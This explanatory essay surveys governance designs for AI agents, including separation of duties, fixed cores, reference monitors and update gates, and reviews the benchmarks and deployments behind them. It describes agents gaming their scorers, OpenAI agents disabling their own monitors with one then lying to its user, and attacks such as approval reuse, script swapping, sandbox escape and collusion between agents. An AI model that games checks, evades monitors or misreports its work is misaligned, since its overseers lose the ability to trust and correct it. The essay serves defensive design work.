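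Clark and Wilson's most basic rule is that anyone who may create or certify a program may not also run it on live data, so changing how the system works takes at least two people. A monolithic agent breaks this rule because it writes, certifies and runs its own updates. Clark and Wilson also noted that the method fails when employees collude.

James Madison made a related argument about government in *The Federalist* (1788), essays defending the proposed US Constitution. He did not expect written boundaries between legislature, executive and judiciary to hold by themselves, so he wanted each branch to have the legal means to resist the others and its officers to have personal motives for doing so. Software can supply the means, because a program can be built to reject commands, but motives are harder to supply because a reviewing model has no office to defend.

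### One command, four roles

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested the Three-Department Governance Architecture for agents that run commands on a computer. The name comes from imperial China, where separate departments drafted, reviewed and carried out decrees. The architecture puts four roles between the agent and the operating system: a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The gate is an ordinary program that applies a file of 17 rules, so an agent's arguments cannot change its decisions.

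Suppose the shop's agent wants to run a script that deletes an old file of complaints.

1. The planner writes the request as a structured intent, with separate fields for the operation, the full path of the file and any further details. It can also send an ordinary text command, but text is harder to judge because the same path can take many forms.
2. The gate compares the request with its rules and answers allow, ask or deny. "Ask" passes the decision to a person, and silence counts as refusal. The gate also records a digest of the script, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
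3. The executor computes the digest again just before it runs the script. It refuses if the script has changed, or if the agent has already used the approval once.
4. Every ruling and result goes into a ledger that accepts new entries but no edits. The auditor reads the ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. It has no say in whether a command runs.

Jing added both safeguards on approvals after tests showed they were needed. An early version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the script and run the replacement. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. It blocked 100% once each approval worked only once.

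Jing assumes that the agent is the adversary, either on its own or because someone has hijacked it with malicious text. It also assumes that the agent can send any command but cannot write to the gate, the rules or the ledger. The whole design depends on this small core staying fixed.

### What the four roles stopped

The benchmark has 313 cases, which Jing finalized before testing any version of the system. They consist of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rules file. A disguised operation might reach a protected folder through an abbreviated file name, or use Python to delete something that the rules forbid deleting from the command line.

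Jing tested eight configurations, of which the table gives five. It leaves out five disguised commands that were too garbled to run at all.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded (of 117) | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs commands directly | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| A gate checks the text of each command | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
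| All four roles and the digest check | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

A sandbox is an operating system restriction on what a program can access. It doesn't approve anything, and a monolithic agent could run inside one too. The complete system stopped 106 attacks that succeeded under direct execution. The text gate accounts for 64 of these, the rest of the architecture for 15 and the sandbox for 27. So most of the gain came from putting a check outside the model, but about a quarter came from the sandbox, which doesn't depend on dividing roles. The digest check made no difference to disguised attacks, but it raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

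The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those had an effect, or 7.6%. The two totals agree largely by luck, because none of the five attacks that the simulation predicted would succeed actually did. One of the real successes was a clear escape from the sandbox, which blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace on the same disk volume but not on another. Even so, the real sandbox stopped many attacks. With it switched off, 45 of 88 attacks went from refused to executed, and none went from executed to refused.

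The complete system also allowed 23.0% of the openly dangerous operations. In the headline figures, Jing counts every "ask" as permission, assuming that an agent running alone would grant its own request. Fewer operations would get through if an attentive person answered the requests.

The disruption to users was modest. The gate did not refuse any ordinary tasks, but six tasks failed after passing it because it allowed work in some folders that the sandbox had closed.

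For comparison, Jing asked three models to police themselves, giving each the same instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Each model judged 150 of the cases five times. Disguised attacks got past Claude Opus 5 in 89.8% of cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra in 100%. These rates are high partly because, again, a request for confirmation counted as approval. The architecture was also tested on a different sample, so the figures support a large difference but not a precise estimate of its size.

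The models also answered inconsistently. When given the same case five times, at the setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible, their answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. The gate contains no model, so it always gives the same ruling on the same request under the same rules.

Running the benchmark exposed four defects that reviewing the design had missed. One was a programming error that made the system automatically refuse two kinds of request, so it looked stricter when part of it was broken. Another was that the ledger lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. A lock fixed this, but until then the auditor would have read an incomplete record without detecting the loss. The assumption that the agent cannot reach its controls also failed during one run without the sandbox, when two attacks reached the live installation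 over the network and deleted a protected file. A monitor detected the change and Jing restored the file.

All of this concerns actions, and the benchmark contains no agent that learns. The gate would let an agent save the lesson "when a customer is unhappy, grant a refund" because that is a permitted write to a permitted file. A rule could block every write to memory or send each one to a person for review, but it could not separate sound lessons from bad ones. Jing accepts that fixed rules cover only what someone can list in advance, and leaves to future work a model that judges meaning.

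### Letting one part change while the other stays on record

Xi designed Persona-Execution Separation for organisations that want an agent to keep changing but still need a reliable record of what it does. This is difficult because an agent's manner and its conduct both come from text in the same prompt. "Be more generous with unhappy customers" could be a note about tone or a new refund policy, and software that monitors the prompt for changes can't reliably distinguish the two. If everything sits in one trust domain, the organisation has to recheck the agent after every rewording or accept that it no longer knows which edits affected the agent's actions.

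Xi allows that a team could solve the problem within a single domain by labeling each change by type, putting a gate outside the model and attaching its audit records to an identity that never changes. But Xi argues that this would rebuild the separation inside that domain with more effort.

In Xi's design, the persona (the agent's instructions, tone and self-presentation) sits in a lightly governed domain where anyone with access may edit it. Execution sits in a strict domain with written procedures, approvals and an audit record. The persona side submits work orders through a contract bridge between the two domains, and each order names an approved procedure and supplies its details. The bridge checks the order's form, looks up whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person, and records the crossing. Progress summaries return to the persona side. Client records and documents stay in the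 strict domain, except for one class of text, which may leave once the software masks sensitive details. The bridge refuses everything else by default.

The persona has a surface layer, which people may reword freely, and a core, which changes only with approval. The core contains the agent's name, its role and the list of procedures it may start. Audit records refer to the core, so changing the agent's tone does not break the audit trail.

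Xi developed the pattern on a pilot platform for financial firms and then repeated the test with coding agents. The persona set a preference for one of two programming styles, while the procedure of generating code, checking its syntax and reporting stayed the same. Changing the persona left the sequence of tools, the rulings and the audit fields unchanged in all 25 rounds, five for each of five models. The style of the code did change, so the models had read the new persona.

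The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because under separation the code gives persona text no path to the procedure. Xi describes the result as a check on the construction, not a discovery. In a more informative variant, Xi connected the persona to the procedure and had the persona say "skip the test step". Execution changed in all 25 rounds, so text about how an agent presents itself does alter what the agent does once a path exists.

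In an older build of the financial platform, from before the separation, the procedures also did not use the persona, but only because nobody had connected the two. A programmer could have connected them later without breaking any written rule, which suggests how easily such a path could appear.

In the financial product, the bridge's checks took about 0.1% of the total running time, excluding the wait for people to approve requests. However, Xi did not compare the pattern with a single-domain agent, and its own developers, not ordinary staff, ran the pilot. In a small adversarial check, two simultaneous submissions of the same approval could also both succeed, a flaw similar to the reusable approval that Jing found.

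In Xi's system, people edit the persona. A designer could apply the pattern to a self-evolving agent by letting it update only the surface layer. The shop's agent could then learn to apologise earlier without changing the refund procedure. It could also learn that unhappy customers like refunds and send more refund orders, each valid in form. Xi lists persuasion through a permitted work order among the remaining risks. The bridge would record each order, and a manager could trace them all to one agent, but the bridge would stop only orders that broke the procedure.

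### Agents as legislators, people as judges

Jing and Xi divide the work of one agent. Two related proposals apply the idea to whole populations of agents and borrow more directly from constitutions. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) uses "Logic Monopoly" for what is in effect a monolithic design without the self-editing. Ruan argues that the solution is institutions around the models rather than better alignment of each model, and so disagrees with those who would align the agent first.

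The design has three branches. Legislation defines the mission and its limits. Execution performs the task inside enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware that can prove which software they are running. Adjudication checks the output before the system releases it or does anything irreversible, and can refer a case to a judicial body. The rules are written as smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party can rewrite). Ruan's main example is a walk-through, on paper, of securities settlement across several currencies. The working paper comes from the NetX Foundation, whose token is part of the design.

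*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides power among three kinds of actor: agents legislate, ordinary software executes and people adjudicate. The design is for an open market in which agents with different owners work together, so no company can impose rules on all of them.

A proposal to divide up work needs at least five sponsoring agents. Agents then debate it and vote by ranking the options, with at least 60% taking part. A program checks the winning option against a constitution that only people may amend, on points such as the budget and the separation of branches. Another agent fills in a contract template, and a final check compares the contract with what the agents voted for. Finally, agents bid for the tasks.

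The constitution also settles who may set which numbers. Agents choose budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. Only people set the deposit that an agent's owner must put down, the minimum number of voters, the threshold for freezing an agent and the formula for reputation. If $\rho_t$ is an agent's reputation and $S_t$ the score for its latest task, then

$$\rho_{t+1} = \lambda \rho_t + (1-\lambda) S_t,$$

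where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. Agents start at 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a task that scores zero lowers a new agent's reputation to 0.4. If agents could vote $\lambda$ up to 1, no failure would ever lower it again, so they may decide what work to do but not how the system grades them. The same restriction would have suited the shop's refund agent, which judged its own lessons by star ratings.

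Each branch also sees a different part of the record. Legislators see how agents performed but not the internal state of a running task, and executors see the contract but not the debate behind it. Adjudicators see the audit trail and the votes but cannot give orders to the other branches. These restrictions limit how far one branch can tailor its work to suit another, but they also mean legislators must judge a failed task without seeing how it failed.

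*AgentCity* tries to provide the personal motives Madison called for, as well as the means. Every agent can be traced to a human owner, who loses money if the agent misbehaves and so has a reason to correct it. Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that the whole population will behave acceptably if each agent answers to its owner and most owners act in good faith. The claim depends on people's incentives, and it fails for an owner who accepts the fine as a cost of doing business.

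The claim is still untested. Ruan and Zhang report only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts, and describe their main experiments as in progress. They plan to run 200 agents for 200 rounds under conditions ranging from no governance to the complete system, and to add a bloc of colluding voters halfway through. They predict that the governed economy will complete more than 80% of its milestones and the ungoverned one fewer than 40%. A fixed program will stand in for the human adjudicators, and it will be more consistent than real ones. The design also assumes that the clerks who register agents, run debates and write up contracts are honest, although those clerks are agents too.

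### The designs side by side

| Design | Proposes | Approves | Executes | Audits | May change the rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing's Three-Department architecture | Planner | Rule-based gate; a person when the gate answers "ask" | Separate executor | Auditor, from the ledger | Nobody inside the agent's reach | Working system, 313-case benchmark |
| Xi's Persona-Execution Separation | Persona side, by work order | Approval table on the bridge; a person where it requires one | Strict domain, by written procedure | Audit record in the strict domain | Operators reword the persona freely; core changes need approval | Pilot and a 25-round replication |
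| Ruan's three branches | Legislation | Legislation sets limits; adjudication clears results | Agents in hardware enclaves | Adjudication | A political institution that updates shared rules | Case study on paper |
| Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* | Agents | A vote of agents, then an automatic check | Software under smart contracts | Human adjudicators | Agents for task rules; people for the constitution | Five-agent pilot, main experiments in progress |

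A fifth design, the reference model in Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), splits approval between layers of a company's software. One layer proposes an act, another decides whether to permit it, and a third issues the authorisation, which a checkpoint verifies before the act is carried out. A fault in the issuing layer alone should therefore not be enough to widen what agents may do. Goujon claims to guarantee only that every act passing the checkpoint carries a verified authorisation, and only if the checkpoint works, covers every route and has uncompromised keys. The paper's other figures are design targets.

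Jing and Xi have the stronger evidence, but neither tested an agent that rewrites itself. Xi showed that a boundary can keep edits on one side from altering procedures on the other, and Jing found that a gate outside the model stops many actions that the model would let through. A divided self-evolving agent would need both, along with a way to judge whether a proposed lesson is good, which neither design provides.

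### When agents approve one another

In an industry analysis quoted by Jing, Kovrr objects that separation of duties works for people because they cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other". The shop's refund agent might ask the stock-ordering agent to approve its refunds, and approve the stock orders in return. Or it might start a helper, dictate the helper's approval and submit it. The records would list two parties to each decision, although only one had judged anything.

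The objection is weakest where a rule decides, because no agent can approve a request on the gate's behalf or influence the gate with favours. Jing's counting method treats every "ask" as granted, so it gives a rough measure of how much protection would remain if approval by others were worthless. Nine of 117 disguised attacks succeeded on that assumption. But Jing tested one agent at a time and did not study collusion. Two agents might split a forbidden action into permitted halves, with one writing a harmless-looking file and the other running it.

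Helpers are also fairly easy to deal with if the designer treats everything under the same control as one party. In *AgentCity*, any agent or tool inherits its owner from whoever created it, so an agent and its helper belong to the same party. People who own agents in a dispute may not judge it. A designer can apply the same idea to a single system by listing every component whose instructions, memory or permissions the proposer can change, directly or through another component. Approval from a component on that list provides no additional check on the proposer.

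Collusion between agents with different owners is harder to detect. Ruan and Zhang look for it by comparing how pairs of agents rank proposals, using Kendall's $\tau$, a statistic that is 1 when two rankings match exactly and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Pairs of agents that vote as a bloc have high values. With only a few proposals, though, many honest pairs also match. Five proposals have 120 possible orders, so if 200 agents ranked them at random, about 166 of the 19,900 pairs would match exactly. Honest agents that run on the same model would match even more often. Ruan and Zhang concede that a small bloc, or one that coordinates only on important votes, may escape notice.

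Clark and Wilson suggested a simpler defence, which is to choose at random who performs each check. Suppose $k$ of $N$ reviewers would collude with the proposer, and approval requires the agreement of $r$ reviewers drawn at random. The chance of drawing only colluders is

$$\binom{k}{r} \bigg/ \binom{N}{r}.$$

If two reviewers are drawn at random from a pool of ten, three of whom are colluding, the chance that both are colluders is 3 in 45, or about 7%. If the agent could pick its own reviewers, it could choose two colluders every time.

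The formula assumes that reviewers differ. If all ten are copies of one model with the same blind spot, $k$ is in effect either 0 or 10, and drawing lots doesn't help. This is a reason for the shop to have proposed lessons reviewed by a person or a different model that the refund agent can't choose or instruct.

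## The case for a core the agent cannot change

Jing's architecture works only while the agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the ledger. Another remedy keeps that condition but drops most of the division of labour. One agent plans, acts and rewrites almost everything about itself, but it cannot edit a fixed core that sets its permissions, keeps its records, scores its work and can halt it.

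A fixed core is appealing because designers only have to protect what people would use to notice and reverse a bad update. They don't have to predict which updates will turn out badly. The shop's refund agent could reword its instructions, write new tools and reorganise its memory, but it could not extend the 30-day limit, delete refund records, change how the shop calculates its losses or stop a manager from switching it off.

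### Kernels and reference monitors

Operating systems have worked this way for decades. The kernel is the program that controls a computer's memory, files and devices. Everything else, from a browser to a game, runs as a user program and must go through the kernel to open a file or send data. Even if a user program is full of mistakes or rewrites itself as it runs, the kernel can still stop it and keep it away from other programs' data.

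Security researchers call the part that decides whether to allow such requests a "reference monitor". *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tamper-proof authority that every access must pass through and that is not itself subject to the policy it enforces. The classical definition adds that it should be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose the shop's agent cannot edit the payment service but has saved the password to the shop's bank account. The service is tamper-proof, but the agent can pay people without using it. Zou and colleagues add a risk specific to language models, which is that malicious text can change what a model does. The same text can also defeat a safety check that exists only as words in the model's prompt.

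### Exo: a guardian for each new version

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that rewrites its harness in the middle of a task. The design is meant to prevent two kinds of damage. A faulty edit can break both the agent and the code it would use to repair itself, as happened to Gödel Agent. An edit can also erase the agent's history, including the evidence of what it tried and what went wrong.

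Exo therefore splits the harness into two layers. The protected layer holds:

- the execution history, which contains every message, tool call and result, and which the agent can read and extend but not overwrite;
- a store that keeps earlier versions of the agent's memory, skills and other files;
- passwords and other credentials;
- the controls for the sandbox in which the agent works;
- the guardian, a program that decides whether a new version of the agent may start.

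The editable layer, or executor, holds the rest: tools, prompts, the rules for choosing what goes into each prompt, and the agent's procedure for deciding when and how to improve itself. The protected layer keeps the whole history, but the executor's rules determine how much of it goes into each prompt.

An update takes four steps.

1. The executor's source code appears as ordinary files in the sandbox, and the agent edits them with the tools it uses for any other programming.
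2. The agent asks to replace the running executor with the edited one.
3. The guardian, which runs independently of the executor, builds the new version and tests it.
4. If the version passes, the guardian activates it and the task continues with the same history. Otherwise the old version carries on. The history records the request and the outcome in both cases.

Therefore, if the first version of the executor has some property, and the guardian accepts only versions with that property, every later version will have it when it starts.

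Krentsel and colleagues also prove that the history survives any number of edits. If it starts intact and can be accessed only through a layer that never deletes a record, it stays intact after every step, whatever code the agent writes. The proof assumes that the agent cannot reach the storage directly, and they note that Exo's development configuration, which leaves much of the system writable, does not enforce this.

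The guardian offers a weaker guarantee because, by default, it checks only that the new version's source code builds into a program without errors. A version of the shop's agent that refunded everybody would pass this check. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a guardian could also have a model inspect the change or test it in a copy of the environment, but they leave this to future work.

### What Exo's agent did with its freedom

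Krentsel and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from being able to edit its harness. They compared Exo with a version that started with the same harness but could not edit it. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol and were tested on three benchmarks: AppWorld (requests involving everyday apps), SREGym (faults in running services), and Continual Learning Bench (software issues to fix).

| Benchmark | Measure | No self-editing | Exo |
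|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Held-out tasks passed | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| AppWorld | Cost per held-out task | $0.359 | $0.141 |
| SREGym | Median time to diagnose a fault | 81 seconds | 53 seconds |
| SREGym | Cost per fault | $0.892 | $0.584 |
| Continual Learning Bench | Issues resolved | 100% | 100% |
| Continual Learning Bench | Cost per issue, including learning | $0.507 | $0.436 |

Self-editing cut costs and left accuracy about the same. On AppWorld, the agent wrote tools such as one that fetches the documentation for several apps at once, and the total cost, including learning, fell by 43%.

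Exo, this time with GPT-6.1 Sol, trained a character's combat skills to the maximum in an emulated version of the online game RuneScape for $3.71. The same job cost $7.26 with Codex and $7.95 with Pi, another coding agent. Exo spent more than either in the first ten minutes, while it built a combat tool, but less after that. When each agent repeated the job on a fresh account and kept what it had learned, Exo's cost fell to $1.92, Codex's fell to $6.87, and Pi's rose to $10.89. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

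Self-editing helped less when the work did not repeat or the model was weak. Quests each need different steps, and on them Exo cost $0.28 per quest point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi. With GPT-5-mini, a much weaker model, the agent made few edits on AppWorld and did not reuse the tools it created. Its costs and pass rate were close to those of the version that could not edit itself.

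These results show that a fixed core need not severely limit a self-evolving agent. They provide little evidence about safety, because none of the experiments included an attack on the protected layer or an attempt to get a harmful version past the guardian.

### The Infinity Machine: keeping the grade out of reach

Exo's protected layer keeps records and controls which version runs, but it does not score the agent's work. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) makes scoring central to the core. The system works on research problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a circuit with fewer gates. Its "genome" holds prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and the procedure for improving the agent. Its kernel holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the archive of past versions, the spending limits and the update gate.

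In Ganesan's design, the genome holds whatever the agent may legitimately want to change, and the kernel holds whatever would let it change its own grade. The kernel also logs tool calls itself and scores each solution in a separate sandbox, so a grade never depends on the agent's account of what it did.

To change the genome, an agent proposes one limited edit and states the evidence for it. The kernel rejects the edit if it changes even one byte of a kernel file, if scores fall by more than a small allowance, or if costs rise by more than half. A person reviews any edit that produces an unusually large gain, since the agent may have found a fault in the scorer.

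Ganesan applied the system to fourteen problems over six days in October 2026, for about $180 in model usage. The system improved on the best published results for four catalogued open problems in quantum information. In one of these, a circuit that prepares a standard error-protected state, it cut the depth from eight layers to six while keeping the two-qubit gate count at 44.

All of these discoveries came from the original genome, so they are evidence for the search method, not for self-improvement. Only one update that the system wrote for itself, a set of four lessons for the playbook, reached the gate. It raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but it doubled the cost, and the gate rejected it. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the Infinity Machine improves itself on these problems.

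### A protected scorer can still be wrong

The agents in the Infinity Machine could not edit their scorers, but on four occasions they found ways to score well without solving the problem. One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add ten-digit numbers, and the scorer counted adjustable parameters. An agent reduced the count to one in two and a half minutes by writing four of the parameters into the program as constants. The true count under a stricter rule was five. An agent searching telescope data for planets noticed that the scorer set no limit on credit for certain weak signals and submitted 279 of them.

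A fixed core prevents an agent from changing its grade, but the agent can still look for answers that the grader wrongly accepts. The shop's star ratings would have misled its agent just as badly if they had been stored in a database the agent could not change. In two of the four cases, the agents mentioned the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores, so reading those reports is an easy extra check.

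A scorer can also be wrong from the start, and then the core protects the mistake. In one run without human involvement, an agent chose a problem about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list in order, and wrote the scorer itself. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record for 31 inputs was 180. A network with $n$ comparisons should have scored $(186-n)/11$, but the agent entered the range the wrong way round, which gave

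$$\text{score} = \frac{n-175}{11}.$$

The record therefore scored 0.455, and a record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have scored only 0.364. The kernel's validation, an audit by another agent and a separate check of the final result all missed the error. The error did no harm because no agent found such a network. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a different task, so it is not unique to agents.

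### Ouroboros: changing even the core code

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) leaves far less outside the agent's control. Its coding agent can rewrite its main program and the code that organises reviews of its updates. A separate launcher and supervisor start the system, watch its processes and carry out the operator's command to stop. The spending limit is also external. The owner chooses among three modes: one blocks all self-modification, one allows ordinary changes but protects the files that govern the agent, and one also allows changes to those files if they pass review.

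Before a change takes effect, a program runs a set of fixed checks and takes a fingerprint of the edit, much as Jing's gate did with scripts. A panel of models then reviews the edit. The system abandons the change if the fingerprint no longer matches after the review, and it cannot record a clean pass if too few reviewers took part.

The longest public deployment is an agent named Hope, which had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. About 3,600 people had talked to it by then. They could suggest changes, but the agent decided which to pursue. For example, when people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it found the cause and added a guard against duplicates. Its records show 1,085 commits, or saved changes, to its own code and files.

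Reviewing models recently blocked 63.5% of the changes Ouroboros attempted, but that figure does not show how many of the blocked changes were harmful, or how many harmful ones passed. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots. Ouroboros scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, but self-modification was switched off during the test, so the score does not show whether an agent stays reliable as it changes.

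A deletion once wiped out almost all of a working copy that held changes not yet saved to the version history. An existing rescue mechanism was triggered before the operator reset the system. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not give the cause of the deletion, but they use the incident to distinguish two kinds of protection. The agent may change the mechanisms that preserve its own work, while the supervisor must always be able to halt, replace or restore the agent. Without that separation, a mechanism that recovers files after an accident could, after enough updates, also preserve files the operator wants to delete. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case of the agent resisting a shutdown, though they followed only one line of development.

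### AgentKernel: a wider core on paper

AgentKernel addresses a different threat, malicious text in the web pages, files and messages an agent reads. Its core surrounds the agent, which can reach its model, tools and stored data only through three controlled connections. The core holds the keys that prove the agent's identity, filters incoming text, labels each memory with its origin and checks each action before it happens.

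Several parties may set permissions, and the core allows only what all of them allow:

$$S_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{dev}} \cap S_{\text{ops}} \cap S_{\text{ctx}}.$$

The agent can do only what the developer, the operator and the context of the task all permit. If the developer of a shop's agent permits refunds and emails, the shop permits only refunds, and the context rules out refunds after 30 days, then the agent can neither refund nor email a customer who bought shoes a year ago. As long as the agent cannot edit any of the three sets of permissions, no update to its memory or instructions can give it more permissions than it started with.

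Zou and colleagues offer a design and a security analysis, but no experiments. They also concede that the argument fails if the agent keeps any other route to its model, tools or data, and they leave closing those routes to whoever deploys the system.

| Design | Outside the agent's reach | Open to the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exo | History, old versions, credentials, sandbox controls, guardian | Prompts, tools, use of memory, improvement procedure | Tests of cost and accuracy, none with harmful updates |
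| Infinity Machine | Scorers, hidden data, archive, budget, update gate | Prompts, tools, skills, playbook, improvement procedure | Fourteen problems; one self-written update, which the gate rejected |
| Ouroboros | Supervisor and spending limit | Nearly all code, subject to review | 161-day deployment of one agent |
| AgentKernel | Identity keys, input filters, memory labels, action checks | The agent's own program and reasoning | Design and security analysis |

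### Monitors in code that agents can edit

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour during internal coding tasks. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed a monitor and then told the user it had not. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

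In both cases, part of the monitoring depended on code or settings that the agent could change, so the monitor and the agent shared a trust domain. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not established whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. The answer matters a great deal to anyone who relies on a model's dispositions, but it matters less for deciding where to put a monitor, because a monitor that the agent cannot edit is safe from both kinds of agent.

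OpenAI already runs the monitor for its coding product, Codex, in the service that handles requests to the model, where the agent cannot reach it, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists activation probes, which read signals inside a model as it runs, as the lowest layer of its monitoring. These probes have to run alongside the model, so an agent cannot remove them by editing an application.

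After moving the monitor, designers must still decide what it should cover. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI had earlier seen agents launch software that was not monitored, even though the agents themselves were. This violates the second condition for a reference monitor, complete coverage. AgentKernel's design addresses the problem by making every process that a tool starts inherit the tool's restrictions. In the same month, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance that includes a similar measure. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that the agencies urged operators to test controls before relying on them and to route agents' network access through a monitored gateway.

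### What belongs in the core, and who may change it

Under Ganesan's rule about grades, the records a scorer reads need the same protection as the scorer. Suppose the shop's agent cannot alter the program that calculates losses, but can rewrite the tool that records why customers return items. It could then mark every return as faulty stock, and the program would count the refunds as justified.

Dividing an agent into separate modules isn't enough to give it a core it cannot change. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) separates the module that rewrites the agent from the loop in which the agent reasons. But that module may change the agent's goals, reasoning and code, and the paper describes no part that it must leave unchanged. An agent that can replace its goals can also choose new ones under which a failure counts as a success.

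Protecting more of the system leaves less that the agent can improve or repair, and a large core is hard to check. Exo's core runtime has about 20,000 lines of code, while the harness that the agent starts with has about 1,000. In the Infinity Machine, a fault in two kernel programs kept the lessons of the first 16 runs out of the system's memory until Ganesan fixed it. Agents can still report faults that they have no permission to fix. When a checking program supplied with their task crashed, two of Ganesan's agents worked around it and reported the problem.

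In the Infinity Machine, the kernel is "immutable" only in the sense that the agent cannot change it. Ganesan changed it repeatedly, and describes the operator's changes to the harness as decisive for several results. After a poor start on the mathematics problems, for example, Ganesan replaced the list of search strategies by hand, and the next session produced one of the four quantum results. Krentsel and colleagues propose sharing this work with the agent. It may suggest new tests for the guardian as failures are found, but somebody else has to authorise any change to the standard for accepting a version.

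Whoever writes or maintains the core will often be working with a model. Ganesan wrote the harness with help from Claude, the same family of models that runs the agents inside it, and Krentsel and colleagues wrote Exo's code with Claude Code and Codex. Even if an agent cannot change the core while it runs, the core can contain a mistake that a closely related model made when writing it. Maintaining the core can also give a coding agent the access that the core is meant to deny it. OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring while doing this kind of work on internal software. A team can reduce the risk by giving the agent a copy of the core to edit and requiring a person to approve and install the result, which restores a small separation of duties.

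### Permitted actions with harmful purposes

A core that nobody can tamper with or bypass may still approve a harmful action, because its checks cover only what it can observe. Zou and colleagues describe checks on system calls, the requests programs make to an operating system's kernel, as "semantically blind". An agent may write to a file because it reasoned well or because an attacker planted a false memory in it, and the request looks the same in both cases.

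AgentKernel also checks the agent's intentions and the origin of its information. However, one of its filters is a language model, which can let an attack through or block something harmless. Its memory labels also depend on tracing each memory to the right source. Even a perfect label would not have exposed the shop's bad lesson, because the agent drew it from genuine customer records.

The core can combine fixed rules with a model that considers purpose. Clever text can fool a model, so the model should only be able to refuse actions, never to permit what a rule forbids. In the shop, the model might refuse the tenth refund for a cracked kettle in one afternoon, even though every claim was within the 30-day limit. If it didn't, the refund would go through, and a manager would have to find it later in the history, which the agent cannot erase.

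## The case for testing every update before it takes effect

A core that the agent cannot edit protects an update gate from tampering, but somebody still has to decide what the gate should check. Exo's guardian checked only that a new version's code would build. A stricter gate lets an agent propose any update but accepts only those backed by evidence that they make the agent better. This idea is older than language models, and it originally required a mathematical proof as evidence.

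### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. Alongside an ordinary method for its task, the program has a proof searcher, which produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. When a proof succeeds, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

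If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it can keep searching and may find something better. A rewrite that beats this option is therefore worth making at once. Schmidhuber proves that each such rewrite is the best available, given the machine's axioms, resources and initial search method.

The axioms are the obstacle, because they have to describe the hardware, the starting program, the ways the environment may respond and the utility function, including the cost of computation. For the shop's refund agent, they would have to state how customers may react to a refusal and how a model with billions of weights changes its answers when a sentence is added to its prompt, and nobody knows how to write down either. Even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to reject some real improvements, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains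 true statements it cannot prove.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They argue that proof is impossible in practice because the effect of a change depends on the model and the task. An extra tool that helps one agent may hinder another.

The system starts with a single coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and builds an archive of variants over 80 rounds.

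1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to create a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
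4. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step means that the archive has no strict update gate. The best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported faults in real software, came from a line in which scores dipped twice. A gate requiring every update to improve the score would have ended that line. A worse variant in the archive does no harm, because it only attempts test tasks inside a sandbox. A designer can therefore let an agent explore freely and apply the strict test before a variant from the archive replaces the version that serves customers.

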